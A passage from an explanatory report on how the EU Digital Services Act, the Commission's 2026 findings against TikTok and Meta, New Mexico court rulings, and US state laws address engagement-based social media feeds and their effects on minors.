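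Turning autoplay off by default is less paternalistic than banning it. A viewer who likes autoplay may object to a regulator choosing for her, but she would lose little if she could switch it back on in one step and the service remembered her choice. At present, people who don't want autoplay have to change the setting. However, a company can make a default useless by letting people dismiss it without thinking. Instagram turns on some time-management tools by default for teenagers, but EU investigators think they are too easy to dismiss to reduce use much.

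### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's main law on feeds is the Digital Services Act. Three of its duties bear on recommendations.

Under Article 27, a platform's terms must set out in plain language the main criteria behind its recommendations, why some matter more than others, and what users can do to change them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them easily. A company can meet the duty to explain its criteria without publishing their weights. That may not matter much, since the full table of weights Twitter published in 2023 revealed little without the probability of each action.

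**A feed without profiling.** Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to predict things like a person's interests. A newest-first feed of followed accounts or a list of videos popular in the user's country could qualify. The article doesn't require platforms to make this version the default or to meet a standard of quality. In the trials described earlier, people who used TikTok with less personalisation enjoyed it less but controlled their use better, so the option is worth having for some people.

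**Reducing systemic risks.** The same very large platforms must assess the risks their design creates, including risks to minors and users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission's latest case rests on these duties, in Articles 34 and 35, and has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

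This third duty is the vaguest and has the widest reach. It bans no specific feature, and a company may rank by engagement if it deals properly with the risks. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has to show only that the company failed to assess a risk properly or did too little about it, not that a feed made a particular person ill.

### The Commission's three findings of 2026

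The Commission used these duties against TikTok twice in 2026 and against Meta once, each time over how the feed works.

| Date | Service | Changes the Commission suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | disable infinite scroll over time; effective screen-time breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | autoplay and infinite scroll off by default; effective screen-time breaks; a less engagement-oriented recommender |
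| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | rely more on explicit preferences; stop using viewing time to recommend videos; easier controls; regular tests |

The European Commission's February announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. The Commission thinks that TikTok's risk assessment ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also thinks that TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss, and that many parents lack the time and skill to use its parental controls. In a statement to Gizmodo, TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and said it would challenge them by every means available.

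In its July case against Meta, the European Commission makes much the same criticisms (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It also says that tips and links to mental health resources on a separate "safety centre" page don't do enough.

The evidence for the suggested changes is uneven. On people's sense of control, the laboratory study supports switching off autoplay more strongly than ending infinite scroll. Time limits that people chose for themselves cut use by 16% in the American experiment, but the bedtime clips on the Chinese video service raised late-night use. A "break" that appears as another item in the feed might therefore have no effect, or even increase use.

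Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding "contestable" and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The Act doesn't explicitly require autoplay to be switched off, so the Commission has to argue that a milder measure would not be effective. A court could reasonably disagree. Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) draws a different lesson from the cases and calls for clear, binding rules on design.

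### TikTok and viewing time

The November finding deals most directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026) raises the concern that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole". Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations.

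Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials argued that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage when someone sees hundreds of them.

This makes it hard to separate design from content. The remedy is about design, because a rule against using viewing time would apply to gardening videos as much as to dieting ones. But the alleged harm depends on the subject, since nobody worries about viewers being shown one gardening video after another. TikTok could argue that the Commission is objecting to lawful speech about food and sadness. The Commission can reply that it isn't asking TikTok to remove any videos.

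The press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), also says that TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues partly contradicts this. Their accounts watched each unwanted video before marking it "not interested", and cooking videos still fell to about their level in an unpersonalised feed. Officials told Martin that "not interested" stops working after a while. That may be true for people who press it occasionally and keep watching, whereas the audit's accounts pressed it every time. Outsiders can't check which finding is right because the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

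TikTok may have better evidence than either. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the death of a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to the review, he had been in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A control group of that size would let the company measure quite precisely whether its safeguards reduce such exposure, though his case doesn't show that the changes would have saved him.

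Ending the use of viewing time would be a drastic change. TikTok now gets a hundred viewing times from someone who watches 100 videos, but if that person likes only two of them, it would be left with two signals. It would learn new tastes more slowly, and many people would find the feed duller, at least until they got used to pressing buttons to shape it. The change would mostly help people who can't look away from upsetting videos but never like them. It would do little for people who do like them, because TikTok would still count the likes as interest. None of the experiments described so far tested a short-video feed that ignored viewing time, so the size of the drawbacks and of the benefit is a guess.

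TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

All three findings are preliminary, and Dittmer still described the For You case as preliminary on 16 November. The companies can examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing. The Commission can fine a company only if it later decides that the company has not complied, and the fine can be up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. If Meta's revenue in every quarter matched that of the third quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $15.5 billion. Neither TikTok nor its parent company ByteDance publishes its global revenue. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach even a preliminary view on addictive design.

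### Verdicts against Meta in the United States

The United States has no equivalent duty to assess risks, so courts there have mostly dealt with feeds after someone claims to have been harmed. In March 2026, juries found against Meta in two such cases. In one of them, the Los Angeles trial where Zuckerberg and Mosseri testified, the jury also found against Google.

In the other, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, the maximum of $5,000 for each of roughly 75,000 violations. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* summarises the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. The verdict concerns what Meta told people and doesn't require the company to change how it ranks content.

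Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe then heard the state's claim that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, in a three-week trial without a jury. On 6 August 2026, the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and to adopt broad safety measures for teenagers on both services over five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*).

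The judge's order did not require Meta to change how it ranks posts. The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, quotes paragraph 173, which grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The apps may work differently for teenagers in New Mexico, but Meta can still choose the posts they see as it did before.

The $567 million gives Meta little reason to change its ranking voluntarily, because the company takes in that much in about 19 hours at its third-quarter rate. Torrez has said that the same judgment in all fifty states would cost Meta $150 billion, which would be a stronger reason. That figure seems to include the jury's $375 million as well, since scaling up the $567 million alone by population gives only about $90 billion. Meta would owe the full amount only if every state won.

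### Causation and the line between design and content

As defendants do in most of these cases, Meta invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. Judge Biedscheid rejected the defence because, in his view, the state's claim targeted the platforms' design and features rather than other people's content.

The distinction between content and design is easy to apply to infinite scroll, which works the same way whatever the posts are about, but harder to apply to ranking. If a girl becomes unhappy after seeing two hundred dieting videos, the videos upset her, but she saw so many because of the ranking. The company will say her claim is about content, and her lawyer will say it is about design. Both descriptions are accurate, so the outcome may depend more on how a court reads the statute than on how the feed works.

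The other main objection concerns causation. According to the passages rawveg quotes, the judge found that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. A civil court can reach that conclusion on the weight of the evidence, including testimony and company documents. It doesn't have to find that the platforms were the main cause, or separate the effect of the ranking from that of everything else in the apps. The randomised experiments included only adults and found small average effects, so they neither confirm nor refute the judge's finding. But they are a reason to doubt precise claims about how much of the harm a different ranking would have prevented.

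### State laws on feeds for minors

New York and California have tried to regulate feeds directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The ban starts 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. California passed a similar law, SB 976, a few months later. It initially covers users a company knows are minors, and from 2027 it is meant to require companies to determine which users are minors.

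Both laws define an addictive feed roughly as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or her device. They still allow posts from accounts she has chosen to follow, so a chronological feed is the obvious substitute.

The companies mainly object that choosing and ordering posts is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it applies its own standards to a feed. But it left open whether the same holds for an algorithm that responds only to what users do. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the California law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the law's limits on personalised feeds for all such feeds at once, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. The court did block a separate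 rule on showing minors the number of likes.

When Zuckerberg defends time spent as a sign of what people find valuable, he presents the feed as following users' choices. But a company that wants constitutional protection has to stress its own judgement, such as its rules against clickbait or its preference for reliable news. It can make both arguments, since real feeds combine predictions about users with the company's own standards, but each argument weakens the other a little.

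The definition also covers more than engagement ranking. If a service surveyed a 15-year-old about which videos had been worth her time and used her answers to choose the next ones, the feed would still use information about her. Without a parent's consent, the American laws would therefore appear to treat it like a feed built to maximise watch time.

The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, takes a narrower approach. One provision would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired it. The provision would allow a feed based on survey answers, but the word "solely" could make it easy to evade. In the invented service described earlier, video A scored 44 on engagement and had a 0.3 chance of a high rating, while video B scored 36 and had a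 0.7 chance. If the company gave a high rating a weight of 1, the total scores would be 44.3 and 36.7. The service would no longer rely solely on engagement, but every child would still see A first.
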